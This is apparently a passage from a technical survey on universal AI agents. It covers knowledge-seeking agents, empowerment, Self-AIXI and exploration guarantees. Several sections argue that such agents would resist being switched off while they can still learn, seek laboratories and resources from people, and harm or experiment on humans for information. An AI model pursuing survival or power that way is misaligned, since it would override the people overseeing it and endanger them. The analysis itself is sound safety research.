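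*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, because AIXI stands outside its world. It can predict that its percepts will stop, but it cannot represent its own destruction as a physical event that damages the process choosing its actions.

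## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

AIXI values information only for the reward it may bring, so it can stop exploring while it is still wrong about the actions it avoids. Laurent Orseau proved this and later defined an agent that seeks information for its own sake. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it depends on a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. Orseau placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, which learns but does not act. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), adds that AIXI's need for a teacher arguably makes it an incomplete definition of general intelligence. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces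 the idea of knowledge-seeking agents to a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues.

A knowledge-seeking agent has a single known goal, unlike the agents in the power-seeking theorems, so we can work out from its definition whether it would want to survive and gain resources.

### Surprise as utility

The agent keeps AIXI's mixture ξ and its way of planning, and replaces the reward with a utility that it calculates itself. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with a software version of these agents, gives Orseau's two original utilities for a percept eₜ:

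square utility = −ξ(eₜ | history, action)

Shannon utility = −log₂ ξ(eₜ | history, action)

Both versions assign a higher value to a percept the less the agent expected it. Their names come from their expected values. For the square version, this is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and for the Shannon version, it is the Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. The two agents differ most over rare events. A one-in-a-million percept gives the Shannon agent about 20 bits and a one-in-a-thousand percept about 10, while the square agent values the two almost equally.

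In a deterministic environment, surprise is a good measure of knowledge. Suppose four equally likely hypotheses remain, each predicting the next percept with certainty, and only one predicts the percept that arrives. The agent had given that percept a probability of 1/4, so its Shannon utility is 2 bits, and it can now rule out the other three hypotheses.

In the earlier example of an agent that gave up exploring, the first action always gave a reward of 0.5, and the second might start giving reward at some unknown step. A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from the first action because it already knows the result. If the second action has given no reward so far, the probability that it starts to at step n is 1/(n + 2)², which is about one in ten thousand at step 100. The agent can therefore still expect to learn something from the second action, so it keeps trying it. If the action starts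 giving reward at step 150, the agent finds out immediately. If that never happens, the agent never receives any reward, but this doesn't affect its choices.

However, the total surprise an agent can get from a deterministic environment is limited. If the environment has prior weight w, the Shannon utilities add up to at most log₂(1/w) bits, no matter how long the agent lives. In the example, this is 1 bit if the second action never works. If it starts working at step 150, the total is about 15.5 bits, of which 14.5 come from that step. With AIXI's simplicity weights, the limit is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment.

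Orseau proved that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, for a class of horizon functions (rules for how far ahead the agent looks). The earlier theorem that no deterministic policy can achieve strong asymptotic optimality concerns reward, so the two results are consistent. Orseau's agents eventually do as well as possible at seeking knowledge, but they may do badly by other measures.

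### Mistaking noise for knowledge

A device that tosses a fair coin shows the difference between surprise and knowledge. The agent already knows that the coin is fair, so no result changes its beliefs. But each result has a probability of one half, so the Shannon agent still gets 1 bit per toss, forever.

Suppose the agent can also toss a second coin, the earlier one that favours either heads or tails by 80 to 20. Its first toss is also worth 1 bit to the Shannon agent. The second toss is worth only about 0.90 bits on average, because the agent has begun to learn the bias, and once the agent knows the bias, each toss is worth 0.72 bits. After one toss of the second coin, the Shannon agent would therefore rather watch the fair coin, from which it can learn nothing.

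The probability ξ gives a percept is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the agent's belief in each one multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives the percept. A percept can therefore be improbable because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true or because the true environment is random, and neither of Orseau's first two utilities separates these causes. Aslanides gives the example of a detuned television. If it shows one of a thousand equally likely pictures at every step, the Shannon agent gets about 10 bits each time, as much as it would get once for finding the true hypothesis among a thousand. It may watch the television forever and leave the rest of the world unexplored.

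### Expected information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with an agent called KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL-KSA maximises information gain, which measures how far a percept moves its beliefs. If w(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν before percept e, and w(ν | e) its belief afterwards, then:

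information gain = Σ over ν of w(ν | e) × log₂( w(ν | e) / w(ν) )

When planning, the agent does not yet know which percept will arrive, so it takes the average over the percepts it considers possible. This average equals:

expected information gain = Σ over ν of w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the sum, over all percepts e, of ν(e) × log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) ). It measures how much the predictions of ν differ from those of the mixture ξ. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction, expected information gain is zero, even if the percepts are highly random.

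For the coin with the unknown bias, ξ gives heads a probability of 0.5. The hypothesis that the coin favours heads contributes:

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278

By symmetry, the other hypothesis gives the same figure, so the first toss has an expected information gain of 0.278 bits. Subtracting the noise from the total uncertainty gives the same result. The outcome of the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.722 bits of that would remain even if the agent knew the bias.

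| What the agent observes next | Square, expected | Shannon, expected | KL-KSA, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known fair coin, any toss | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias, first toss | −0.5 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Same coin, second toss | −0.565 | 0.904 | 0.182 |
| Same coin, once the bias is known | −0.68 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Detuned television, 1,000 pictures | −0.001 | 9.97 | 0 |

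Aslanides defines the utility slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions give the same expected utility but can give different values for a single percept. If the agent sees a head and then a tail, the tail lowers its confidence that the coin favours heads from 80 per cent back to 50. This raises the entropy of its beliefs by 0.278 bits, so the tail's utility is −0.278 bits on the second definition but 0.322 bits on the first.

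None of these agents can be run exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a finite lifetime, the Shannon agent and KL-KSA both have nearly optimal policies that an algorithm can approach by improving a provisional answer, although there is never a way to tell how close the current answer is. In this respect, they are no worse than AIXI.

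### Three results about KL-KSA

Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA, unlike AIXI, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Roughly, this is because the information still available shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. KL-KSA follows the policy with the highest expected information gain, so when that gain is close to zero, the gain from every other policy is too. A policy's expected gain can only be close to zero if the remaining hypotheses nearly agree about what the policy would lead to.

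This also prevents a dogmatic prior from trapping KL-KSA permanently. Under the dogmatic prior of the previous section, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that leaving a prescribed policy leads to zero reward for ever, so it may never check. For KL-KSA, checking is worth about 0.08 bits, plus a 1 per cent chance of learning whatever else there is to learn outside the policy. It leaves the prescribed policy once it expects to learn more by leaving than by staying.

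The second result is that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, as the last column of the table shows.

The third is that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. For a reward-seeking agent, a trap is bad because it offers little reward, whereas for KL-KSA it is bad because the agent can learn nothing more there. KL-KSA would therefore count a paradise where every day is the same as a trap, but not a miserable prison complicated enough that it could keep learning.

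A trap can therefore attract the agent if the agent believes it is very informative. Suppose the agent's present surroundings offer 1 bit per step for five steps and nothing afterwards. A one-way door leads to a place that offers 4 bits per step for five steps and then nothing. The agent will certainly go through the door, and its discount factor γ determines when. If γ is above about 0.944, the agent first learns what it can from its present surroundings. If γ is lower, it goes through at once and permanently gives up the 5 bits it could have learned there.

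The first and third results are compatible if the agent already knows what the trap is like, because then it has nothing to learn by entering. An agent that only suspects a trap may eventually enter it to find out, since it cannot easily learn what is inside any other way. If the dogmatic prior happened to be correct, KL-KSA would still eventually leave the prescribed policy and get stuck.

### Tests in small worlds

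In various toy experiments, Orseau and colleagues found that KL-KSA behaved as the theory predicts. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared all three knowledge-seeking agents in larger worlds. Their standard test was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and perceives only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile dispenses a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step. Since the exact calculations are impossible, the agents planned only six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, with γ at 0.99. The researchers averaged 50 runs for each agent and scored the knowledge-seekers by how much of the maze they explored.

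In one set-up, the agent knew the maze layout but not which tile held the dispenser. With a hundred equally likely positions, it had at most 6.6 bits to learn. Once it found the dispenser, only the random timing of the rewards remained unpredictable. The square and Shannon agents stayed beside the dispenser. By the Shannon measure, its noise provides 0.81 bits per step, so nine steps there provide more than the agent could ever learn about the maze. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more than the other two.

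In the other set-up, the agent was unsure about each tile separately, so it had far more to learn. All three agents explored more, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It kept learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward. An approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring at about step 150 in both set-ups.

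Aslanides also tested the agents with a tile that produced random observations. The square and Shannon agents became "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while KL-KSA explored normally. In the maze with the random dispenser, the square and Shannon agents collected significantly more reward than the approximation of AIXI, which was trying to collect reward. Aslanides could not explain this result. The square and Shannon agents stay at the dispenser because it is noisy, but that does not explain why the AIXI approximation did worse.

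The Shannon agent's results depend partly on an arbitrary maximum utility, which the researchers had to choose because the planning method requires one and Shannon utility has no upper limit. The ranking of KL-KSA above the other two agents is more reliable because it matches the theory. The experiments don't provide evidence for or against power-seeking, because nobody in these mazes could switch the agent off and there was nothing for it to acquire.

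### Would KL-KSA seek power?

Survival is the easiest part of the case to prove. Expected information gain is never negative, and an agent that receives no more percepts gains nothing. If death is worth 0, as Martin and colleagues assume, then no policy is worse than certain death, and any policy expected to teach the agent something is better. The proof does not apply to the square agent, whose utilities are never above 0, so under the same assumption it would rather die than go on observing. Adding 1 to each of its utilities would reverse this preference without changing which experiments it prefers.

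The value of better instruments also follows from the definition. Expected information gain is the average of a convex function of the agent's posterior, so a source that is more informative in Jones and Ostroy's sense is worth at least as much as a less informative one. A toss of the biased coin is worth 0.278 bits, and an instrument that measured the bias directly would be worth 1 bit. Similarly, a position that allows every experiment another position does, plus some new ones, is worth at least as much because the agent chooses the best from a larger set.

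The remaining steps are informal claims that laboratories, computers and energy would greatly increase what the agent could learn in the actual world, that the agent would come to believe this, and that it would have to take these things from people or prevent people from interfering. The first two are plausible for a capable agent that has learned a lot about its surroundings. The third depends on how much people are willing to give the agent. Tarsney's point that most real choices open some options and close others also applies, since an agent that seizes a laboratory may lose the cooperation of the scientists who work there.

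Thorstad's objection that agents have several goals at once does not apply to KL-KSA, which has only one. It would do any amount of harm to gain a thousandth of a bit of information if it had no better way to learn. In an abstract collected by Auer, Hutter and Orseau in *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning*, Orseau remarked that an intelligent robot should try to get hold of the remote control that delivers its rewards. KL-KSA lacks this motive because it receives no rewards. It would also learn nothing from a device that let it choose its own observations, because it would know in advance what they would be.

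The main argument against lasting power-seeking is that information can run out. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, its total expected information gain over any lifetime is provably at most that entropy. Its interest in survival therefore fades, and once it has nothing left to learn, it is indifferent between continuing and being switched off.

How reassuring this is depends on the prior. AIXI's simplicity weights have infinite entropy, because they fall off too slowly with program length for the average to converge. An agent can still gain only limited information about any particular environment, since evidence can raise the true environment's weight from 2^(−K) to at most 1, where K is the length of that environment's shortest program. But for a complicated world that limit could be enormous. Some hypotheses also cannot be tested yet. Aslanides gives the example of emeralds that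 are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, which an agent can rule out only if it survives until Wednesday. There is always another such hypothesis about a later date, although a simplicity prior gives most of them very little weight.

An agent that values survival only for what it can still learn may also risk destruction to learn more. Suppose KL-KSA can learn 4 more bits safely, and an experiment would teach it 10 bits but has a known 50 per cent chance of destroying it before it sees the result. Ignoring discounting, it can expect to learn 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 7 bits if it runs the experiment first, 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 bits if it runs the experiment last, and 4 bits if it never runs it. A patient agent therefore protects itself until it has learned everything it can learn safely, then runs the experiment.

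The same goes for other things in its environment. Like the robot in Turner and colleagues' example, KL-KSA would avoid breaking a vase at first, if it were patient and could learn something by handling the vase. But if it did not know exactly how the vase would shatter, it would eventually break it to find out. This argument is informal, as it assumes that the agent can learn something from destruction that it cannot learn in gentler ways. If so, KL-KSA keeps options open only until it has learned what it can from them. People are complicated and hard to predict, so such an agent would have some reason to keep them alive while it studied them, but also to experiment on them.

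## Empowerment as a measure of control without reward

KL-KSA values control only as a means of learning, so it stops seeking control once it has nothing left to learn. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. It uses no reward function. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks power for its own sake, so no theorem about instrumental convergence is needed to predict its power-seeking. A more surprising claim, made in 2025, is that AIXI also maximises empowerment, although its only goal is reward.

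### A channel from actions to observations

In information theory, a channel turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the most information the output can carry about the input. Empowerment treats the environment as a channel whose input is the agent's action and whose output is a later observation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it for a state s as:

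empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

Here A is the action, S′ is the later observation and H is entropy, measured in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is the mutual information between action and observation. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions at random, so empowerment measures the influence the agent could have, whatever it does.

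| What the buttons do | Uncertainty without knowing the action | Uncertainty knowing the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each with its own outcome | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four buttons, all with the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four buttons, each giving one of four outcomes at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Two buttons, each giving its own outcome 80% of the time and the other's 20% | 1 bit | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |

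When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. On a grid where the agent can stay put or step in four directions, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in the open, 1.58 in a corner and 1 at the end of a corridor. The same calculation applies to longer action sequences.

Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid it. The same drive would keep the agent out of any trap with a single outcome, however rewarding that outcome was.

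### Comparison with information gain and POWER

Empowerment and information gain can each be high when the other is zero. An agent that fully understands the room with four separate outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment and nothing to learn. An agent that can only watch someone else toss a coin of unknown bias can learn about the bias but has zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues write that high empowerment satisfies an agent that maximizes empowerment, even if it knows little about its environment. Its incentive to survive therefore doesn't fade as it learns, unlike KL-KSA's.

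Empowerment differs more subtly from POWER, because both measures increase with the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose the agent can settle in any of k outcomes, with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER is then k/(k + 1), while empowerment is log₂ k.

| Outcomes available | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
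| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Extra outcomes soon add very little to POWER, but each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit of empowerment. An empowerment maximiser would therefore give up a guaranteed choice among four outcomes for an even chance of having either 1,024 outcomes or only one, because the gamble raises its expected empowerment from 2 bits to 5. The same gamble lowers expected POWER from 0.8 to 0.75.

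Turner and colleagues give two further kinds of counterexample in an appendix. One concerns the number of steps the agent looks ahead, which the designer has to choose. For example, an agent might start in a corridor from which it can enter either of two rooms, each leading straight back to the corridor. If it looks an odd number of steps ahead, it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it looks an even number of steps ahead, it must be in the corridor, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the agent looks further ahead, whereas POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

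The other kind concerns choices made along the way. Suppose the agent picks one of two rooms now and will be in one of two gardens afterwards. In one environment, each room leads only to the garden on the same side. In another, the agent can pick either garden from either room. The two environments have equal empowerment at every horizon, but an agent that wants the left room and the right garden can get both only in the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring influence over the whole sequence of states could fix this, which would give 1 bit for the first environment and 2 bits for the second.

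The measure ignores what the agent wants, even when it counts whole sequences. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that decides which parts of the environment respond to the person. If the robot lets the person flip seven irrelevant switches but blocks all four goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. If it freezes the switches and unblocks the goals, the person can attain any goal with certainty but has only 3.70 bits.

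This example was built to separate the two measures, but they also disagree in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 of these, each with 50 states and with every outcome a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by the average chance of attaining a goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Control that the agent has not learned

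*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes the standard empowerment maximiser as having complete knowledge of its environment's dynamics. A learning agent has to estimate the channel, and it can mistake control it has not yet learned for noise.

In the two-button room, an agent that can press repeatedly has a true empowerment of 1 bit. But if it does not know which button is which, it estimates its empowerment at 0, as if the buttons were random. If it is 80 per cent confident which is which, its estimate is 0.278 bits. More generally, Salge and colleagues show that an agent that cannot tell which state the world is in never has more empowerment, on average, than one that can. This applies to the two-button room because the rule connecting buttons to outcomes can be treated as part of the hidden state.

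*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the same point about agents that have not yet learned their options. These agents cannot tell their options apart, so they might as well have no control. Such an agent would rather stay with a lamp whose two switches work 80 per cent of the time than enter the two-button room.

The agent would correct this mistake if it planned for its own learning. Suppose it treats its estimated empowerment as a reward in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, with γ at 0.9. It can then foresee that one press will reveal which button is which, and that it will have 1 bit of empowerment at every step afterward. This gives the two-button room a value of 9 and the lamp a value of only 2.78. For an agent that learns its model as it goes, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses a remedy that takes less computation, scoring uncertain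 states closer to the highest possible empowerment.

Learning does not always raise an agent's estimate of its empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily increases its empowerment. But suppose an agent thinks a switch is equally likely to control a light perfectly or to have no effect on its random flickering, and so estimates its empowerment at 0.19 bits. Learning which is true changes the estimate to either 1 bit or 0, so it rises on average but falls half the time.

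An agent can also overlook control it has because it has never tried the actions that provide it. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, all but two of the actions lead to the same outcome, and those two each lead to a different one. An agent that learns by acting at random would almost certainly never find these two actions. It would estimate its empowerment as 1 bit on the left and 0 bits on the right, although the true figure on the right is about 1.58 bits.

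Current methods for large environments have a similar limitation. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment, the influence of the agent's actual behaviour. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) trains a policy to maximise effective empowerment and uses the result to estimate potential empowerment. The estimate leaves out any form of control that training never finds.

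### Self-AIXI and the claim about universal AI

The claim that AIXI maximises empowerment starts from Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through possible futures as AIXI does. It has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over policies, which gives more weight to policies that have predicted its past actions well. It takes the action that would bring the most reward if it behaved as ζ predicts from then on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, because people also plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

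Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add a policy-regularisation term to the value of each action:

− λ × ln( π*(a) / ζ(a) )

Here π* is the optimal policy and λ sets the size of the term, which is meant to draw ζ towards π*. The original Self-AIXI does not include this term, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0. The term also depends on π*, which the agent is still trying to find. If λ is positive, as in the paper's main text, the term most favours actions that the optimal policy never takes. Drawing the agent towards π* would require a negative λ, which appears in one passage of the appendix.

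The argument then turns to variational empowerment, a way of approximating empowerment when exact calculation is too hard. A model q looks at the outcome and guesses which actions the agent took. The better its guesses, the closer the approximation comes to the true mutual information. Hayashi and Takahashi let ζ play the part of q and arrive at this expression, where the sum is over the steps ahead:

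variational empowerment = − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ) + empowerment

They argue that, as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum and that, because Self-AIXI comes to resemble AIXI, AIXI is an empowerment maximiser.

### Why accurate self-prediction is not control

The conclusion does not follow, because the divergence can be zero while the other term is as low as possible. Suppose a closet has one state with a reward of 1 per step, and a hall has four states with a reward of 0.5 each, any of which the agent can move to at every step. The optimal policy is to enter the closet and stay there. An agent that does so and predicts its own behaviour perfectly has zero divergence and zero empowerment, whereas its empowerment in the hall would be 2 bits.

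In variational empowerment, improving q makes the estimate of control more accurate without giving the agent more control. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) separates optimising q from optimising how actions are chosen. For a given way of choosing actions, the best q is the true posterior over actions given the outcome. Maximising the mutual information over ways of choosing actions is a second problem, and choosing which state to be in is a third.

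Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation of the expression also has a problem. It uses the optimal policy where the definition has the posterior probability of the actions given their outcome. The posterior is the probability that the agent pressed a particular button, given that it ended up in X, whereas a policy gives the probability of the next press, given what has happened so far. If an agent presses one of four buttons at random and each has its own outcome, the policy gives every button a probability of 1/4, but the posterior gives the button that was pressed a probability of 1.

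If the mutual information is meant to describe what an optimal agent actually does, it may be zero, because an agent that maximises reward never needs to act at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that maximising this kind of information requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. If the mutual information is meant to describe the agent's potential influence, it depends on the agent's state and not on how well the agent predicts itself.

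The premise that ζ approaches π* is doubtful too. Hayashi and Takahashi rely on the proof by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Kim and Lee report that this proof makes unjustified assumptions, and they prove a weaker guarantee for a version that sometimes explores at random. Even a sound proof that the two agents eventually achieve the same value would not show that their policies become the same, because different actions can be equally good.

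The paper does support the narrower conclusion that if designers add a real empowerment bonus to an agent's reward, the agent will prefer whichever of two equally rewarding regions gives it more control. Power-seeking can then come from the bonus as well as from the agent's other goals. Hayashi and Takahashi also observe that getting reward often requires control, but this is the familiar instrumental argument, which for AIXI still depends on the prior.

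### When a bonus helps and when it misleads

Even if AIXI's objective does not include control, designers add bonuses for curiosity or empowerment to the agents they build. Lidayan and colleagues explain these bonuses as rough signals of value in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They split the value of a hyper-state into the value of opportunity and the value of information. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical state would be worth under its original beliefs. The value of information, in their sense, is how much the agent's experience so far has added to that.

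In the earlier example of a safe action and an untried one whose bad case is reversible, the value of opportunity is 5.6 when p = 0.2. A successful trial raises the total value to 10, and a failed one lowers it to 5. The average after a trial is 6, so the information adds 0.4 on average.

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no bonus for gathering information, but many practical algorithms undervalue information, like the earlier agent that planned on average dynamics. A bonus can correct this if it tracks the value that the algorithm misses. Rewarding information gain works well when everything about the environment is useful for the task, but it distracts the agent when much of what it could learn is irrelevant. Rewarding surprise fails when the agent can watch random noise, such as a detuned television, as it did for the Shannon agent.

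Lidayan and colleagues write the mutual information behind empowerment as a difference between two entropies:

mutual information = H(action) − H(action | next state)

The first term rewards trying varied actions, which tends to produce useful information. The second penalises states in which the agent's actions have no recognisable effect, such as being caught by a predator. This explains a 2015 result by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende, whose empowerment-driven agents walled themselves off from flowing lava and hid from predators, even in a tiny corner where they could do little. Such a bonus is useful where losing control usually means danger, but it misleads the agent where the available control is worthless, as with the seven switches, or where the best outcome leaves little to control.

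An empowerment bonus can change whether the agent chooses the closet or the hall. With a bonus of 0.3 per bit at every step, the hall gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per step, while the closet still gives 1. The agent now chooses the hall and loses half of the reward its designers cared about.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one form of bonus that never has this effect on a Bayes-optimal agent, whatever the environment:

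bonus = γ × φ(new history) − φ(old history)

The potential φ can be any score of what the agent has experienced so far, including its current state. Let φ be 0.6 in the hall and 0 in the closet and at the entrance, with γ at 0.9. Entering the hall earns a bonus of 0.54, and each later step there brings a penalty of 0.06. The discounted penalties total 0.54, which cancels the bonus, so the agent chooses the closet again. A bonus of this form can guide an algorithm while it learns without giving it a lasting preference for control.

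Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result for ordinary learning algorithms, which are not Bayes-optimal. If φ is bounded and never decreases during training, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus eventually comes close to maximising reward alone. They tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they gave the agent a bonus for its distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. When they used the greatest distance reached so far as φ, it learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without any bonus. Empowerment can fall, so it does not meet the condition that φ never decreases, but the highest empowerment the agent has reached so far would.

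## Exploration and the risk of irreversible loss

A curiosity bonus can also make an agent explore too much, which may be worse than exploring too little because some mistakes are permanent. Theorists have worked out how much an agent must explore to be sure of eventually acting well in any environment. In a dangerous environment, an agent that explores that much loses the options an optimal agent would protect.

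### A guarantee that a trap can satisfy

Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value any policy can achieve in the true environment after the history hₜ, and let V(hₜ) be the value of the agent's own policy. Both are discounted averages of rewards between 0 and 1. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter defined the two versions of asymptotic optimality, the guarantee that AIXI lacks:

strong asymptotic optimality: V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0

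weak asymptotic optimality: (1/t) × Σ over k ≤ t of ( V*(hₖ) − V(hₖ) ) → 0

The agent must meet the condition with probability 1 in every environment in some class, which here contains all computable environments. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two slot machines except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it chooses the worse one. It makes only ten mistakes in the first thousand steps, so its average gap shrinks to zero and it can meet the weak condition. But it fails the strong condition because the gap returns at every mistake.

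Both versions compare the agent with the best policy only from the agent's current situation. If the agent has walked into a trap where every reward is 0, the best policy from there also gets 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets the strong condition.

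The guarantee allows disasters, and meeting it can require an agent to risk them. The table shows this for the earlier choice between a safe action and an untried one that may lead to a trap. It lists the agent's long-run reward and how far that reward falls short of the best the agent could still achieve.

| Policy | Untried action is good | Untried action leads to the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries it | Reward 0.5, gap 0.5 | Reward 0.5, gap 0 |
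| Tries it at some point | Reward 1, gap 0 | Reward 0, gap 0 |

Only an agent that tries the action has no gap in either case. It cannot tell the cases apart beforehand, so it must try the action even if it is almost sure that doing so leads to the trap. At p = 0.2, a Bayes-optimal agent would stay with the safe action forever. An asymptotically optimal agent can delay the trial, but not forever. With γ = 0.9, waiting fifty steps reduces the expected loss, discounted to the start, from 3 to about 0.015. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) conclude more generally in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain treasure.

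### Agents that explore enough

Occasional random actions are not enough for either guarantee. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. Over its whole life, the agent will explore while the door is open only once on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), so it may never find out what is behind the door. The agent also needs to explore for many steps in a row, because a reward may appear only after a long sequence of the right actions.

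Leike and colleagues studied a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws an environment from its beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps that account for nearly all the discounted weight. When γ is 0.9, the first 44 steps account for 99 per cent of it. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent draws it repeatedly and learns what the optimal policy leads to. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the optimal value and the value the agent achieves shrinks to zero. They also showed that the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. They left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later described it as such.

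Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp, an agent that normally acts like AIXI. When the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it switches to the policy of the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent keeps learning, but its bursts of exploration become rarer. According to Leike and colleagues, this makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

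The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which was the first agent with a proof of strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At each step, the probability that it takes the action prescribed by a particular m-step expedition is:

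min( 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain )

The constant η sets how inquisitive the agent is. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, so it completes a given two-step expedition with probability at most (1/12)², or 1 in 144. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its total probability of exploring falls to zero.

Inq must choose at random when to explore, because a deterministic agent that keeps exploring is certain to start an expedition at infinitely many moments, and its value drops at each of them. Inq's chance of exploring at any one moment becomes tiny, which keeps its value close to the best possible, but it can still explore infinitely often. The proof also requires that Inq does not keep becoming more far-sighted as it ages.

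### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues (2020) showed what these guarantees imply in a dangerous world. Their theorem assumes the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. Without this assumption, an agent that had found permanent maximal reward could safely stop exploring.

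An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation recurs infinitely often, and following some computable policy for k steps from that situation causes the event with a probability of at least ε each time. Here k and ε are fixed, and ε is above zero. If no such combination of situation, policy, k and ε exists, the event has become inaccessible.

The main step is the Try Everything Lemma. Given any computable deterministic policy, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

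To see why, suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and has pulled a lever 99 times without benefit. It never pulls the lever again, though it has many more chances to. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the hundredth pull, then gives a reward of 1 per step forever. This environment is also computable, so the guarantee has to hold there. Since the agent never makes the hundredth pull, it has the same experience in both environments. But in the second it could get 1 per step and is getting 0.5, so the gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of pulls.

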